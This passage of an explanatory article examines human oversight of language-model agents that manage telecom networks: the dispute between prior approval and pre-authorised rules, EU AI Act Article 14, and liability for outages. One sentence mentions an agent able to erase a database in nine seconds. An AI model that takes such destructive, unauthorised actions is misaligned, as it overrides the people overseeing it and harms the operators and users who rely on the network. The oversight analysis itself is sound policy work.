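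Nokia has a commercial interest in customers trusting automation. However, its view is compatible with the caution of Zhang and colleagues, because permission to restart one function is much narrower than end-to-end authority. Three of those researchers, including the lead author, work at Nokia Bell Labs.

Cui and colleagues put more weight on the individual decision. Their Internet-Draft of July 2026 calls human review "necessary" and has a person weigh the evidence, uncertainty, impact and authorisation before a recommendation reaches the network. One reason is that the model may lack local knowledge, such as how much risk the operator will tolerate.

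The draft is not binding, although it uses the capitalised "MUST" of a technical standard for some requirements, including a syntax check before a configuration reaches the reviewer and a record of each audit. It is intended as an informational document and was submitted for discussion in the Network Management Research Group, part of a research body that works alongside the internet's main standards organisation. This version expires on 2 January 2027 unless it is replaced before then. 3GPP's formal definitions of the autonomy levels do not settle how much authority a model should have.

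The two positions differ most over routine changes, such as the response to a denial-of-service attack in the draft's example. Attackers flood a customer with traffic, and an agent proposes a filter to block it. Cui and colleagues want an operator to check whether the filter would also block legitimate users or break an agreement with a customer, but the attack continues during the check. Under Nokia's approach, the operator could authorize the agent in advance to filter traffic to an attacked address for ten minutes, except for customers on a protected list.

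Reviewing each change adds safety only when the reviewer knows something the rules omit, so its value depends on how much of the reviewer's knowledge the operator can write down in advance. An operator can easily list protected customers, but the list will not include an agreement that a salesperson made by phone yesterday. The engineer on duty may not know about that agreement either. Cui and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, since they list as an open question how to make review "a meaningful control step rather than a procedural confirmation".

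### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight but applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A network-management agent falls into this category only if it is intended as a safety component and the digital infrastructure it helps manage is critical.

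A telephone company easily meets the infrastructure part, because the Act's preamble refers to a list in an earlier EU directive that includes public communications networks, internet exchange points, cloud services and data centres. An office's private network would not normally qualify.

The safety part is much narrower. According to the preamble, a safety component directly protects the physical infrastructure, or people's health, safety and property, but the infrastructure can function without it. Its examples are systems for monitoring water pressure and for controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Software used only for cybersecurity does not count. On this reading, an agent that reroutes traffic or writes router settings would usually fall outside the category, even on a national network, because its job is to run the network.

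An agent that detects and repairs failures of emergency calls is harder to classify. The Act's formal definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people's health or safety, and the Optus outage showed that a network fault can do that. The preamble helps courts interpret the law but does not override it, so a court could choose the broader reading. The Act also exempts systems that pose no significant risk and only do narrow or preparatory work, which might include an agent that sorts tickets for an engineer.

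If a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

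A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name also has the provider's duties.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A human on the loop could therefore satisfy the law, so Article 14 is closer to Nokia's position than to the Internet-Draft. But the oversight must be effective, and a stop button is of little use against an agent that can erase a database in nine seconds. For fast, irreversible actions, prior approval may be the only oversight that works. Given the experiments on reviewers, the duty concerning automation bias also looks weak, because people who know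 about the bias can still miss errors.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, an operator in the EU can give an agent commit authority without complying with Article 14. Other duties already apply, whatever caused a fault. EU telecoms law requires providers of voice services to take all necessary measures to keep emergency calls available, and EU cybersecurity law requires operators to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

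### Who is liable for an outage?

No court appears to have decided who is liable when a language-model agent causes a network outage. When Fierce Network asked Nokia and Ericsson, both said it would depend on how the operator deployed the agent, the commercial agreements, the authority the agent had, the applicable law and the facts of the incident. That is probably accurate, but it gives an operator no assurance that its supplier would pay. The operator would have to settle this in the contract before giving the agent any authority.

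Regulators and customers are likely to turn to the operator first. The Australian regulator took Optus's mobile business to court over its emergency-call failure, although a contractor had locked the gateway. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal rejected the argument that a chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Both cases suggest that a company can't avoid responsibility by blaming the contractor or software it chose, though neither involved an agent changing a network.

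Some claims against the agent's supplier may succeed. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data if a defect was the cause. They can't use the directive to claim for purely financial losses, such as a day's missed sales, which make up much of the harm in an ordinary outage. The family of someone who died after a failed emergency call might have a claim, but would have to link the death to a defect in the agent. The European Commission had proposed separate rules on liability for AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

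Records will matter in any of these disputes. Sunay and Akhil Gokul of Ericsson both stress audit trails of what an agent did, why and under whose authority. Cui and colleagues propose a record that includes the time, the agent's identifier, the operator's decision and the final command, but not who made the decision. A network operator would have to add the approving engineer's name. To judge whether that engineer was careless, an investigator would also need to know what the approval screen displayed and how long the engineer had to read it. If the screen left out the age of a measurement, the fault may lie with whoever designed it.
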